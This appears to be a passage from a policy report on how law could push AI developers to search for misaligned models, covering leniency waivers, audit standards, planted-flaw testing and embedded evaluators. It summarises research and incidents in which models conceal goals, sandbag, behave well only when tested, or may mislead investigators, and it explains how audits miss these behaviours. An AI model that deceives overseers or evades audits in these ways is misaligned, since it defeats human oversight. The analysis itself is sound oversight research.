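The Justice Department offers companies leniency while also making their misconduct more likely to be discovered. It pays whistleblowers up to 30% of the first $100 million the government recovers, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Corporate Fraud Enforcement*. If an employee reports misconduct both internally and to the department, the company can still escape prosecution by reporting it as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 120 days after the internal report. This gives managers a reason to take an employee's warning seriously, but a whistleblower can't reveal misalignment that nobody has looked for.

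### What a waiver for misalignment should cover

The government could safely waive fines for producing a misaligned model if the developer itself found and reported the misalignment. It could also protect employees who reported a suspicious signal through an approved channel, as long as they had not deliberately caused the fault.

Punitive damages are a harder case. In the earlier example, a written record of misalignment raised the developer's loss after an accident from $5 billion to $15 billion. A court could waive this increase by ignoring the record if the developer had contained the danger as soon as it had evidence. But a developer that found a fault and released the model unchanged should face the full $15 billion, because otherwise the waiver would protect the conduct it was meant to prevent. Ramakrishnan objects that ordinary compensation is often too small to make companies careful,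 which is another reason to limit the waiver to developers that act on what they find.

Four duties should remain whatever the developer reports:

- **Containment.** It stops the dangerous use at once, including use inside the company.
- **Correction.** It removes the cause or keeps the restrictions in place, and someone else checks the result.
- **Notice.** It warns customers, other developers and members of the public who may be in danger.
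- **Compensation.** It pays for harm the model has already done.

Having to compensate victims will still discourage some searches, especially after release, when a finding may help earlier victims prove their cases. The waiver would work best before release, because there are usually no victims yet. Harm is also easiest to prevent at that stage.

A developer could abuse the waiver by reporting late. Suppose its researchers find evidence of deception in March, but the developer doesn't report it until September, two days before a newspaper publishes the story. The reporting deadline should run from the day any employee had reasonable grounds for suspicion, and the developer should lose the waiver if it reported only because it was about to be found out. Regulators would need dated logs and stored copies of the model to determine when the evidence appeared.

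Developers could also stage discoveries. A company might leave an easily repaired fault in a model, announce it to gain a reputation for openness, and stay quiet about a goal the model is concealing. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that firms may similarly report minor harms so that regulators look less closely for serious ones. A waiver should therefore cover only the fault the developer describes and should never reduce how often the developer is inspected. A developer that deliberately created the fault should get no waiver.

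Leniency for repeat problems needs more careful rules in AI than in environmental law. EPA denies leniency for recent repeat violations, but the same kind of misalignment may appear in every new model because developers reuse their training methods. If a second finding automatically ended protection, a developer that had reported one concealed goal would have a strong reason not to examine its next model. The FAA's approach fits better. It judged repeated violations case by case, and it reopened a closed case over similar earlier violations only if the company had not carried out the agreed fix. An AI developer could likewise keep its protection if it had completed the agreed fix and the misalignment came back anyway.

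### Making the safety response cheaper

Even if regulators waive the penalty completely, the $1.2 billion cost of the full response still stops the developer in the example from looking. Regulators could reduce that cost by first requiring only that the developer restrict who may use the model, which costs $200 million and cuts the chance of harm from 10% to 2%. If the developer must make the full response only when further tests show that the restriction is inadequate, a finding benefits the developer if the chance of that is below about 18%.

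Graded steps can also leave harm that is worth preventing. With the restriction alone, expected harm is still $2 billion, and spending another $1.2 billion would prevent it. Regulators should therefore require the full response if they can do so without discouraging developers from looking for misalignment. Restricting customer access also does little if the model is dangerous when the developer uses it, or if the model can get around the restriction.

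A timetable agreed with the regulator could save the developer money while still restricting the model's use. The FAA's comprehensive fix is a useful precedent because it combined an immediate stop with a dated schedule for the rest of the work. An AI developer that kept serving low-risk customers while it retrained the model would lose less revenue than by withdrawing the model completely. It would also know the likely cost of a finding before it began to search. The schedule should be adjustable, though, because nobody yet knows how long it takes to remove a concealed goal.

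Much of the cost of a delay can come from losing customers to rivals. Suppose $0.6 billion of the response's $1.2 billion cost is revenue lost this way. If all the leading developers paused together, the response would cost the developer only the other $0.6 billion, and with the sanction waived, a finding would leave it only $0.1 billion worse off. Society would not save the same amount, because it would also lose the benefits of the rivals' models during the pause.

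A shared pause makes the most sense if a finding suggests that rivals' models have the same fault, for example because they were trained with the same method. But developers might press one another not to look if one developer's finding could stop the whole industry, and a company that is falling behind might exaggerate a weak signal to halt its competitors. An independent body would have to decide whether the evidence justified a pause. Rivals could first have a short period to check their own models, and those that found nothing after an adequate search could continue.

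Antitrust law is another obstacle. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that companies risk breaking it if they share safety information directly with each other, and argues that they need a government or private intermediary. An agreement to delay products would probably be legally riskier than sharing information, so developers would want explicit legal permission before joining one.

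### Legal protection in exchange for oversight

Ball also proposes a broader scheme in which governments would authorise private organisations to certify AI developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, and in exchange for it developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers' misuse of their models. Several certifiers would compete, each with its own standards and ways of checking compliance.

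This bargain would reward oversight itself, so a developer would not have to find a fault to benefit. But it covers misuse, such as a criminal using a model for fraud, and a model that pursues a concealed goal may cause harm without anyone misusing it, so the protection would do little to reduce the cost of finding misalignment. It could even increase that cost if a developer lost its certificate after reporting a finding. A developer that lost a certificate worth $1 billion would lose more than it saved from the waiver of the $0.8 billion sanction. Certifiers should instead withdraw certificates from developers that search badly or fail to respond to what they find.

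Competing certifiers might also attract clients by asking less of them. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this and would have the government oversee the certifiers. Those safeguards would need to be unusually strong for misalignment, because a shallow search for it is so hard to spot.

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in the US Congress in June 2025. The bill would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors use their models. To keep this protection, developers would have to publish certain documents about the models and update them within 30 days of discovering a significant new failure. A developer that searched less would therefore have fewer failures to disclose and could still keep its protection.

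Critics of legal protection argue that it can make companies careless about preventing faults. Pfaff and Sanchirico report that Dana made this objection to environmental audit immunity in 1996 and favoured higher fines for violations that outsiders detect. Later evidence partly supports the objection. Guerrero and Innes compared pollution across American states and industries from 1989 to 2003 and found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, while more sweeping immunity increased it. Factories are very different from AI developers, but this result is a good reason to start with a narrow waiver and make any wider protection depend on how thoroughly a developer searches.

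## How can a minimum search be required and checked?

Protection that depends on a thorough search needs a standard for what counts as thorough. American law on contaminated land has long had one. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the government can make the current owner of polluted land pay to clean it up, even if an earlier owner caused the pollution. Buyers who didn't know about the pollution can avoid this liability, but only if they made "all appropriate inquiries" before buying the land.

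### What a land buyer must do

Suppose a company wants to build offices on the site of an old dry cleaner. Under the federal rule, which appears in eCFR's *Innocent Landowners, Standards for Conducting All Appropriate Inquiries* (2005), the company or its consultant must:

- interview the current owner and occupants, and past ones if necessary;
- study old maps, photographs and building records back to the first use of the site;
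- search government records, for example for leaking storage tanks within half a mile;
- inspect the site and look over the neighbouring properties;
- search for cleanup liens, which are claims on the property for the cost of an earlier cleanup;
- consider what the buyer already knows, what local people know, and whether contamination explains a low price.

An "environmental professional" must do or supervise most of this work. A licensed engineer or geologist with three years of relevant experience qualifies, as does a science graduate with five years or anyone with ten. The professional gives a written opinion on whether the site shows evidence of contamination and signs a declaration that the inquiries followed the rule. The report must also list data gaps, meaning required information that nobody could obtain despite good-faith efforts, and explain how much they matter.

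The buyer must make the inquiries within a year before the purchase, and must do or update the interviews, record searches, inspection and declaration within 180 days before it. The buyer can reuse another person's report after updating these parts.

The rule also limits how much a buyer must do. The professional needs to gather only information available within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. Soil sampling is optional, so a buyer can comply and still miss a solvent under the car park.

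Land buyers have less reason than AI developers to avoid bad news. They didn't cause the pollution, and they can walk away or ask for a lower price. Since 2002, a buyer who finds contamination can also buy the land anyway and keep a form of legal protection by dealing with the contamination responsibly. An AI developer has already paid to train the model by the time it finds a concealed goal.

Lawmakers could still copy much of the format. A developer's report could list the model versions, layers and transcripts that nobody examined, and any suspicious signals that nobody resolved. The search results could expire whenever the developer trained the model further, since a clean result in March proves little about a version retrained in May.

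### Hours, methods or results

A legal minimum could specify what goes into the search, which methods the developer uses, or how often the search succeeds.

| What the law specifies | How a regulator could check | How a developer could comply and still find little |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as 2,000 hours of skilled work with access to the weights and training data | Payroll, computing logs and access records | Spend the hours on the least suspicious transcripts |
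| Methods, such as a deception probe and a feature dictionary for every release | The code, the results and a stored copy of the model | Run each tool once and explain away the signals |
| Detection probability, such as finding 70% of planted flaws | A test on models with flaws that the searchers don't know about | Train the searchers on the kinds of flaws the test uses |

Inputs, such as hours worked, are the easiest to check, but they are a poor guide to results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind of search at the UK's AI Security Institute. One team trained five models, two of them to hide some of their abilities during tests. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which two. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the two deceptive models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. With another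 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. If a law had required only 160 hours of work, the first search would have met the requirement despite being wrong about four of the five models.

Methods matter more than hours, but a fixed list of methods could also mislead a regulator. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent investigate 56 models, each with one hidden behaviour. Every investigation had the same budget of about 25,000 tokens (pieces of words). The agent identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time using only ordinary chat. The best additional tool, which used a second AI model to write varied passages for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58%. One interpretability tool, which steered the investigated model towards honesty, lowered it to 22.3%, partly because the steered models reported faults they didn't have.

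A law that required the honesty tool would therefore have made these searches worse. A law that specified the detection probability instead would avoid this problem, because the developer could choose whatever method works, but somebody would have to measure that probability.

### What the European Code and company policies require

To ensure a minimum search, the European Commission's Code relies mostly on the quality of the methods used. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and run lighter tests at chosen points throughout its life. They will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. That exception should rarely apply to concealed goals, since no existing method can rule them out.

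An appendix to the Code is more specific and requires signatories to use methods that minimise the chance that a model deceives them during an evaluation, according to Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The examples include fine-tuning, better prompts and more computing power for the model's answers, which are mainly ways of getting a model to show its full abilities. The Code also covers outside evaluators' access. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists activations, gradients (which show how changes to the weights would alter the output) and chains of thought among the things they may need.

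A developer that follows all this still has to decide how many features to read, how many signals to pursue and when to stop. The Code ties the depth of the work to the risk, but the developer makes the first estimate of that risk. A developer that has barely searched may honestly estimate that the risk is low.

Company policies are no more precise. The *Safety Security Framework* (2025), METR's example for developers, combines testing at set points with safety margins and open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. It requires state-of-the-art methods so that developers don't underestimate a model's capabilities. Under its policy, Anthropic plans alignment assessments that make meaningful use of interpretability, but a week of reading features and a six-month project could both fit that description. No one could calculate a detection probability from any of these phrases.

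### Measuring a search with planted misalignment

To measure how well a search works, researchers need models with known flaws. They train misalignment into copies of a model, give the copies to investigators who don't know what the flaws are, and count how often the investigators find them. The investigators should also get some copies without a planted flaw, because otherwise they could score well by reporting a flaw in every copy.

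*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, reports an early test of this kind. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn a high score in training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the objective, using feature dictionaries, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

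This suggests that access matters, but one team's failure isn't enough to show how much. The training data also contained documents that Marks and colleagues had written to plant the flaw, a clue that teams would not have in a real search.

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat a test once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used the AI agent, which they could run 16 times on each model with each set of tools. They planted 14 hidden behaviours, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, they trained some models on documents describing it and others on conversations demonstrating it. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

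The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained with documents and the weaker concealment method, but only 22.2% of the time on those trained with conversations and the stronger method. Interpretability tools raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with stronger concealment.

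These results are disappointing for interpretability, though the agent was part of the problem. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a feature dictionary returned features about the format of competitive programming problems. The agent had the right clue but kept asking generic questions. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger agent might have used the same evidence better.

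The scoring was also generous, because the agent made ten guesses and needed only one to be right. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model that had none. A regulator would need to know that rate as well as how often the agent finds real problems.

### What a good score proves

Suppose a developer's team finds 18 of 20 planted flaws. Its success rate is 90%, but it may have been lucky. A team with a true detection probability of 72% would find 18 or more about one time in twenty. At the usual 95% confidence level, the one-sided lower bound on the team's detection probability is therefore about 72%.

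| Planted flaws found | Success rate | Lower bound on the detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 74% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 72% |
| 59 of 59 | 100% | 95% |

Taylor and colleagues used only ten models in all, including those in a practice game, and said they could not estimate a detection rate. The flaws must also differ, because a team that finds twenty versions of the same flaw has mainly shown that it can find that flaw.

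The detection probability determines how reassuring a clean search is. If the chance of misalignment was *p* beforehand and the search never gives false alarms, the chance that remains after a clean search is

*p*(1 − *e*) / (1 − *pe*)

A search that finds nothing lowers *p* from 5% in the earlier example to about 1.5% if its detection probability is 72%, but only to about 4.5% if its detection probability is 10%. With the earlier figures for harm, the expected loss to society from releasing the model falls from $500 million to about $145 million after the first search and about $452 million after the second. After either search, a developer could truthfully announce that it had searched for misalignment and found none.

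If nobody has measured the detection probability, a clean result is even harder to interpret. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) makes a related point about audits that count failures. If an audit finds 18 failures and is known to catch 60% of them, there were probably about 30, but if the share it catches is unknown, 18 is only a minimum. The paper also warns that if audits get worse at catching failures as AI systems grow, the results can stay flat while the systems become much less aligned. Regulators would therefore need to remeasure the detection probability for each new generation of models.

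### Planted flaws and real ones

The calculation assumes that investigators find real misalignment as often as they find planted flaws. Planted flaws may be easier to find, because training a model for one narrow purpose can leave obvious marks. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 models with planted traits and found that comparing a model's activations before and after the training could reveal the subject of the training. Misalignment that develops gradually over months of ordinary training might leave no such trace. If investigators detected real misalignment at half the measured rate of 72%, the chance of misalignment after a clean search would be 3.3%, more than double the 1.5% above.

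Investigators in these tests also know there is probably something to find. A team that has examined ten sound models in a row may look less carefully at the eleventh.

A capable model could also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical coding assistant with a 50% chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code in 1% of all tasks, including tests, passing 1,000 tests cuts the chance of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But if it can tell tests from real work and misbehaves only in real work, passing leaves that chance at 50%. Planted flaws that show up in any conversation therefore don't measure how well investigators would handle a model that hides its misbehaviour during tests.

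Planted flaws can also be harder to find than real ones. Taylor and colleagues note that their red team trained the models directly to deceive investigators, which could make them harder to catch than models that became deceptive by accident. In particular, the models did not need to reason about the deception in writing, where a monitor might have seen it.

Poor training can distort the score too, because a broken test model can make a tool look weak. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined models that other researchers had released for such tests. In one set, the training had damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation and made their written reasoning easy to distinguish from the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method. One interpretability tool, which translates activations into likely next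 words, improved most at revealing the planted rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. They found a similar pattern in 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026).

Regulators should therefore use a score on planted flaws to compare searches, not as the true chance of finding a concealed goal. A team that finds 18 of 20 planted flaws might be good at finding real ones, but a team that finds only 3 is very unlikely to be. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a test model keeps its general abilities and resembles the original in its reasoning and activations, and a regulator could require those checks. Planting flaws in several ways would also help, since nobody knows which way produces flaws most like real ones.

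### How large the penalty must be

A developer that would rather not look for misalignment needs a reason to comply. Suppose the law requires a search that costs $10 million and has a 60% chance of finding misalignment if it is there. If the chance of misalignment is 5%, the search has a 3% chance of producing a finding, which would cost the developer a net $1.5 billion. Complying therefore costs $55 million on average, with $10 million for the search and $45 million for the possible finding. If a regulator checks one developer in five, the penalty for not searching must exceed $275 million for complying to be less expensive on average.

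| Situation | Expected cost of complying | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $55 million | $275 million |
| The government waives the sanction, so a finding costs a net $0.7 billion | $31 million | $155 million |
| Half the checks fail to notice an inadequate search | $55 million | $550 million |
| A warning sign has raised the chance of misalignment to 50% | $460 million | $2.3 billion |

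The $1 million maximum penalty under California's SB 53 would be far too small to enforce a minimum search, even if the regulator checked every developer. The waiver from the previous section would help, because a smaller penalty is enough to make a developer search when it has less to fear from a finding.

The last row is the most worrying, because a penalty that works in ordinary cases fails when the developer already suspects something. Regulators could always check after a warning sign, and the penalty would then need to exceed only $460 million. But they would have to know about the warning, which is why a duty to keep and report early signals matters.

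A regulator could also block a release until the developer submitted a search report. A developer could then no longer skip the search unnoticed, but it could still report on the shallow search described earlier, which cost less than $5 million on average. The better search costs about $50 million more, so if the regulator closely checked one report in five, the penalty for a shallow search would still have to exceed about $250 million to deter it.

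Under this approach, the regulator penalizes a developer for failing to search, whether or not the model is misaligned. The regulator doesn't have to wait for an accident or prove what a search would have found.

### Ramakrishnan's extra damages

Ramakrishnan suggests four laws that would instead punish a poor search after someone has been hurt:

- A developer that wrongfully harmed someone would pay damages beyond the victim's loss if it had not discovered and disclosed the harmful incident, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so.
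- It would also pay extra if it had not employed competent, independent investigators to examine that kind of risk periodically.
- After certain catastrophes, officers and directors of a developer without such investigators would have to pay compensation themselves.
- After such catastrophes, a developer and its leaders could also face penalties for not using a specific precaution that a comparable developer used, if the precaution would plausibly have prevented the harm.

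The first would do little about concealed goals before release, because it concerns harm that has already happened. The second is closer to a minimum search. The third adds a penalty for the people who set the budget, who might ignore a fine the company would pay but not a large one they would have to pay themselves.

The fourth could turn one company's interpretability work into a standard for the others. If Ash, the hypothetical developer with a strong interpretability team, used a method that exposed a concealed goal, Cedar would take a risk by ignoring it. But victims would have to show that the method would plausibly have worked on Cedar's model, and results on planted flaws could help them do so. The rule would also give companies a reason to keep their best methods secret from one another, or to discourage a competitor from adopting an expensive one.

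Extra damages have to be very large because they apply only after an accident. In the example, a developer that doesn't search has a 0.5% chance of causing harm (10% of 5%). To make a $55 million search worthwhile, the extra damages would have to exceed $11 billion, even if victims always won. That is 40 times the $275 million penalty and, added to the $5 billion the developer would lose anyway, more than a developer worth $15 billion could pay.

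Ramakrishnan also warns that a developer facing ruin after one disaster may take bigger risks, hoping to earn enough to survive, since it has little left to lose. The arithmetic supports his view that the law must also require investigation in advance, though extra damages could still help against a developer that deceived the regulator.

### Box-ticking and ageing methods

Any minimum search could become a formality. A consultant who inspects land every week can fill in the same report each time, and an interpretability team could do the same. The land rule reduces this risk by stating the inquiry's purpose as well as its contents, and by requiring the professional to explain any gaps. A test with planted flaws reduces it further, because a team that only fills in the report will miss them. The regulator would have to keep inventing new flaws, because developers would otherwise prepare for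 the old ones.

A legal minimum could also keep bad methods in use. The land rule lets buyers follow a standard from the industry body ASTM, and regulators update the rule to refer to new editions. When they adopted the 2021 edition, they kept accepting the 2013 edition until February 2024. Eight years between editions may be acceptable for inspecting land, but in interpretability it would leave developers using tools that other researchers had abandoned.

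The European Commission's Code recognises alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently, and it avoids naming fixed ones. The experts who chaired its drafting also want the EU's AI Office to keep issuing guidance as the field changes, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *AI Act Documents*. This flexibility lets a developer argue that its weak method is a promising alternative. The AI Office could use planted flaws to test that claim. A developer could then use any method that found at least as many of them as the accepted methods did, without raising more false alarms.

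### Small developers

A $10 million search is a minor expense for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but it would bankrupt many start-ups. The chairs of the European Code say they drafted its safety chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. Under the AI Act, a company is presumed to be in this group if training its model used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the chairs worry that this threshold may soon cover too many models. The Code also lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways.

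A small company can release a dangerous model, so exempting companies by size alone would be a mistake. Many small developers adapt a model trained by a larger one. They could rely on the larger developer's search and examine only what their own training changed, much as a land buyer can update an existing report. Automated agents could also make a basic search much cheaper. A small developer that trained a very powerful model from scratch should have to do the same minimum search as everyone else, perhaps with public funding.

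### A good search and a false report

A developer could run an excellent search and lie about the result. The standards for inputs, methods and detection probability don't prevent this. A team that finds 18 of 20 planted flaws might discover a concealed goal in the real model and not report it because of pressure from a manager.

A signed declaration would help a little, because an investigator who signed a false one would put her career at risk. Automatic records of every test would help more, if the developer couldn't edit them. But an investigator could still see something worrying in the records and describe it as noise.

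A better safeguard would be to hide from the search team which version of a model the developer plans to release. The regulator could have someone outside the team prepare ten unlabelled copies of the model. One would be the release version, and the others would have either planted flaws or harmless extra training. The team would submit its findings on all ten before learning which was which. If it withheld suspicious signals, it would also fail to report planted flaws, which would lower its score.

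This would multiply the cost of the search, although agents could do much of the early work. It would fail if the team could recognise the real model, for example because members had helped train it or the planted flaws had left obvious traces in the other copies.

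## Does it help to let outsiders search or to make developers prove safety?

An outside investigator doesn't lose $1.5 billion when she finds a concealed goal. She has no launch date to protect, and an important discovery may help her career. But if the developer chose and pays her, she may lose a client.

Suppose an evaluation company earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years unless it reports something unwelcome. Reporting misalignment would then cost it $10 million. If others have a 10% chance of later discovering misalignment it left out, the penalty for the omission must exceed $100 million to make reporting more profitable than silence. Few evaluation companies could pay that much. The developer can also get lenient evaluations without bribing anyone, by hiring evaluators with a reputation for leniency.

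### Auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy for this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. Factories said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

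The experiment covered 473 factories. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They had engineers from independent colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

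Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Duflo and colleagues presume that these were less likely to attract the regulator's attention than much lower ones. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

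Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories. These factories faced the greatest risk from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not tell which mattered most. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, for example, a factory could secretly pay an assigned auditor.

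An AI regulator could copy the random assignment and the central fund, but repeat measurements would be harder to copy. An engineer can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but if two teams find no concealed goal in a model, both may have missed one. If misalignment were deliberately planted in the model, the regulator would know what the teams should find.

### What an AI auditor needs to see

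In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them and mainly judge a particular system. At the higher levels, they examine the whole company and rely less on its claims. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet, but at level 4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the developer.

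The proposal would give auditors access to a model's internals and to the company's staff, governance records and records of how it allocates computing power. The records matter most for detecting strategic ignorance. In the hypothetical, an auditor who examined only the model might miss its concealed goal, but one who read the project records could discover that a manager had cancelled a three-week check.

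Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors' independence by requiring them to disclose financial ties, standardising their contracts so that developers can't shop for a favourable auditor, and imposing a waiting period on anyone moving between an auditor and a developer. They say only that alternatives to having developers pay auditors urgently need to be explored. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already evaluate AI models and could gain work from such a system.

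### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR took no fee for investigating the attack on Hugging Face, so its work shows which problems remain when money is not the main problem. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned for two days.

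They saw more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including their unedited reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, and had to ask for any further data. The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.

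OpenAI selected the first 285 or so records by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much broader set. The investigators then took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Auditors could use a similar check whenever a developer chooses the evidence.

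The investigators couldn't read everything, so they relied on AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found errors in the agents' analysis and could not rule out that the agents had misled them.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, but METR could state whether the deletions were important. In a footnote, METR admitted that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. This worry affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. Even an evaluator that takes no fee depends on developers for future access, so a developer can influence it without making a threat.

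According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since asked for better terms, under which investigators could run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the METR report suggested that the law should require developers to submit to an investigation after any serious enough incident. That would give investigators less reason to worry about being invited, but a concealed goal that had caused no incident would not trigger an investigation.

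### The embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, after Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its employees, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the terms:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Limits |
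|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees tell it |
| Goodfire | Models' internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers less than METR had proposed |
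| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Lasts six weeks, and it can't publish results on models used only internally |

Transluce's work could be the most informative about strategic ignorance, because it concerns how well OpenAI searches. Goodfire will do the most interpretability work, but its independence is the most doubtful. Mowshowitz says Goodfire's role looks much like contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

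Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the omissions limit its conclusions. These rights are valuable because they at least let readers learn where Apollo could not look.

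The rules on talking to staff are weaker. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance. None of the evaluators can read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use for messaging. If an unapproved researcher wanted to tell Apollo that a manager had cancelled the follow-up to an alarming probe reading, OpenAI would learn of the conversation before the two could discuss it in any substance.

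Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the evaluators' teams. OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that evaluators may ask to speak to other employees and that the company expects to deepen the arrangements. The pilot improves on METR's six days on site in July and August but falls well short of what Altman promised. The evaluators also depend on OpenAI for their next assignment, unlike the auditors in Gujarat.

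### Audits and whistleblowers in law

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary, and California's SB 53 doesn't require an audit. Under SB 53, a large developer must explain how it uses outside evaluators and, when it releases a new model, report how far those evaluators were involved. Cedar, the hypothetical developer with no interpretability team, could comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluators. The European Code generally calls for signatories to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, but signatories choose the evaluators and can do without them if they can't find anyone qualified.

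An employee can reveal something an auditor might never think to ask about, such as a search for misalignment that the company stopped. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager with the power to investigate.

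The protection for reporting violations is especially useful because SB 53 makes large developers follow their published safety frameworks. A researcher could report that a manager had cancelled a check the developer had promised in its framework, without having to show that the model was misaligned. If the framework included no such check, she would have to argue that an unexplained probe reading was itself evidence of a specific and substantial danger, which is much harder.

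SB 53 doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell. This gap is serious because OpenAI has just dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over contact with outsiders. Some employees speak publicly only after leaving. Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned around the same time and warned that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. Lawmakers could protect employees who tell an accredited evaluator that the company stopped, narrowed or refused to fund a particular search. But Cedar has no interpretability researchers who could tell an evaluator what it chose not to examine.

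### Making the developer prove safety

Lawmakers could instead require a developer to show that releasing a model, or training it further, is safe enough before doing so. The developer would do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the model in the hypothetical, the objective might be a chance of misalignment below 2%. The argument would be the reasons the searches justify that figure, the evidence would be the search results, and the scope would be one version of the model and certain uses.

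This reverses the developer's incentive. If the chance of misalignment starts at 5%, a developer that doesn't search can't meet the 2% limit. By the formula in the previous section, a clean search lowers the chance to 2% if the search had about a 61% probability of detecting misalignment that was present. If the release is worth $4 billion, the search costs $30 million, and the developer loses the release's whole value if it finds anything, searching leaves it more than $3.8 billion better off on average than not searching. Under the misalignment trigger, a similar search left it $75 million worse off.

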